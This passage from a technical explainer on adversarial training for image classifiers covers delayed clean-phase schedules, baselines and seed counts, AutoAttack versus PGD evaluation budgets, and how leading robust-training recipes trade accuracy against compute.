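| Equal learning rate after the switch | Use the same rates, in the same order, in the adversarial phases | Larger or smaller adversarial updates |
| Several seeds | Repeat each schedule with different starting weights and image orders | Chance differences between runs |
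| Separate validation set | Choose the start epoch and checkpoint on held-out training images | Selection of results that happen to suit the test set |

No single baseline satisfies the first three controls, but three runs cover most of what matters. The first trains adversarially for 100 epochs, the second trains on clean images for 30 epochs and then adversarially for 70, and the third skips the clean phase and trains adversarially for only 70. All three use the same learning rates in their last 70 epochs. The difference between the second and third runs is the benefit of the clean phase, and the difference between the first and second is the effect of using attacked rather than clean images in the first 30 epochs.

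The equal-compute comparison is the most important one for anyone who wants to save time. The main experiments on hard switches described earlier kept the total number of epochs equal. They show that a clean phase saves time with little loss, but not whether a shorter run of ordinary adversarial training would do the same. In the example, the 78-epoch baseline should cut its learning rate at about epochs 59 and 70, in proportion to its length. If this baseline matches the delayed run, the clean phase has no advantage over training for fewer epochs.

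### How many seeds and images

In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a PreAct-ResNet-18 trained with ten-step PGD reached 46.95% accuracy under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 0.54 points over three seeds. If the five start epochs in the example were equally good and their scores varied this much between seeds, the best of five single runs would typically score 0.6 points above the true average. A search with one run per start epoch will therefore almost always seem to find an improvement.

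With the same standard deviation, an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference at the 5% significance level takes about six seeds per schedule. For a half-point difference, it takes about 20. Three seeds are enough only for differences of around two points or more. A standard deviation estimated from three runs is uncertain, and other recipes vary less, so it is worth measuring again.

A practical compromise is to run each start epoch once, then train the baseline and the best delayed schedule with new seeds. Excluding the original runs from the final comparison removes the selection bias in the winner's favor. Two new seeds for each of these schedules raise the example's total time from 10.5 to 19.4 hours, and it then takes 32 later runs to save as much time as the search used.

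Using more held-out images also makes the estimate of robust accuracy more precise. When robust accuracy is near 50%, the standard error is 1.6 points with 1,000 images and 0.7 points with 5,000. Testing every network on the same images makes comparisons more precise, because networks tend to fail on many of the same ones. Even so, 1,000 images are better suited to early stopping than to choosing between start epochs whose robust accuracy differs by half a point.

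### When AutoAttack looks easier than PGD

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the four attacks in AutoAttack. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, one using the usual classification loss and the other using a loss that targets specific wrong classes. FAB searches for the smallest change that moves an image across the decision boundary, and Square Attack changes square patches of the image without using gradients. An image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks, so AutoAttack accuracy should normally be lower than accuracy under PGD alone.

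The *Ignition Phase* results seem to contradict this because Wang and colleagues ran the two attacks at different budgets, which are listed in the paper's appendix. Ordinary PGD training scored 36.2% under AutoAttack at 8/255 but only 32.2% under 100-step PGD at 10/255, which allows larger changes. Under 20-step PGD at 8/255, it scored 40.9%, which is higher than its AutoAttack score, as usual.

Training with and without the clean phase can still be compared despite the mismatch, because both networks in each comparison faced the same attack. Each arrow in the table goes from the result without the clean phase to the result with 20 clean epochs. ADT trains against a distribution of perturbations for each image instead of a single one.

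| Method | AutoAttack, 8/255 (%) | 100-step PGD, 10/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 36.23 → 36.21 | 32.23 → 32.21 |
| TRADES | 19.61 → 21.91 | 14.17 → 15.81 |
| ADT | 34.76 → 35.38 | 30.69 → 30.11 |
| MART | 32.27 → 33.74 | 31.11 → 30.27 |

The paper's claim of comparable robustness therefore holds for ordinary PGD training. Its claim of slightly better robustness has weaker support, since the gains for ADT and MART turn into losses at the larger budget. The larger budget may not be the cause, because the type of attack also changed and the differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. Repeating both attacks at 8/255 and 10/255 would separate the effect of the budget from that of the attack, and running more seeds would show whether the differences are due to chance.

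The clean phase's largest gain for PGD training, from 41.3% to 44.9% on CIFAR-10, was against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which in this paper limits the overall size of the change rather than the change to each pixel value. The gain therefore concerns a different threat model from the one used in training. On MNIST, AutoAttack used a budget of 64/255, apparently eight times the training budget, so the 2.3-point loss there is weak evidence about robustness within the training budget.

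The optimizer also helps explain why these baselines were so low. Pang and colleagues found that replacing SGD with Adam lowered a ResNet-18's AutoAttack accuracy from 48.5% to 44.0%. Wang and colleagues used Adam, at a higher learning rate. A clean phase might help less when the baseline is well tuned and uses SGD.

### Other misleading comparisons

Shortened tests can also produce apparent gains. To save compute, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used only three of AutoAttack's attacks on a quarter of the test images. Its accuracies were about half a point higher than those on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses the full AutoAttack. The difference is harmless when every network is evaluated with the same test, but it is as large as many of the reported benefits of a delay.

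According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, Carlini and colleagues recommended in 2019 that researchers use several kinds of attack, tailor attacks to the defence, and check that each attack has converged. When comparing start epochs, a simple convergence check is to double the number of PGD steps. If accuracy falls noticeably, the original attack was too weak. Accuracy should also fall towards zero as the perturbation budget becomes very large.

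Even a strong attack can be an imperfect test. Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. They judged 727 of the attacked images invalid because people could no longer recognise the original class or saw a different one. Such images limit a network's measured robustness at a perturbation size of 8/255, though they probably have little effect on the comparison of two schedules.

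### What leading recipes do

Most leading recipes for robust image classifiers use adversarial examples from the start. The top recipe on CIFAR-10 is not very recent. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still ranked the 2024 network of Bartoldson and colleagues first, and the 98 models that *VanillaBench* (2026) took from RobustBench for the 8/255 budget were all published between 2018 and 2024.

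The WideResNet-94-16 was trained on 500 million images, most of them generated, and reached 93.7% clean accuracy and 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. It used TRADES with ten-step PGD, and its stated settings include no delay or ramp. The stated reason for these settings is that they follow an earlier recipe by Wang and colleagues, which also used TRADES on generated images.

Three things could explain why a delay would add little accuracy to such a recipe. TRADES trains on both clean and attacked images from the first update. Most images appear only once or twice, so the network has little chance to memorise them. Clean accuracy is already close to that of many networks trained only on clean images.

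A delay could still save a great deal of compute. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that an adversarial update takes nine times as much computation as a clean one. They measure computation in forward passes and count an ordinary backward pass as two, so a clean update takes three. Each PGD step takes two because the attack computes gradients only for the image, not the weights, so ten steps take 20. The attack also needs one pass on the clean image, and the TRADES update takes six, for a total of 27.

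If a clean update takes one ninth of the compute of an adversarial one, using clean updates for the first fifth of training would save 0.2 × (1 − 1/9), or about 18%, of the training compute. This is close to the 20% that Bartoldson and colleagues saved, at equal robustness, by better balancing network size and the amount of data. Delaying adversarial training could therefore be worth testing even if it didn't improve accuracy.

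Researchers choose schedules for large vision-language models for different reasons. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang and colleagues chose adversarial pretraining because brief fine-tuning on ImageNet harmed performance on other data. ΔCLIP's three training stages amount to a ramp, but they come from earlier work on efficient CLIP training, and their stated purpose is efficiency rather than easier learning.

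Recipes for robust fine-tuning vary more. Ngnawé and colleagues train on clean data first and then gradually strengthen the attack, because a full-strength attack from the start can stop a clean-pretrained backbone from learning a new task. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a comparison of 40 backbones on six datasets, used ten-step attacks at 4/255 throughout training. It found that robust backbones were clearly best when compute was limited, while convolutional networks with ordinary supervised pretraining often did best after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning.

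The fixed attack may explain part of this difference. At the same attack budget, some of Ngnawé and colleagues' clean-pretrained networks needed 25 epochs or more before they began to learn the task. Such networks would be very unlikely to start learning within the five epochs of the comparison's short fine-tuning runs, however good their features were. A short clean period or a smaller attack budget might narrow the gap, and repeating the five-epoch runs with either change would test this with fairly little compute.
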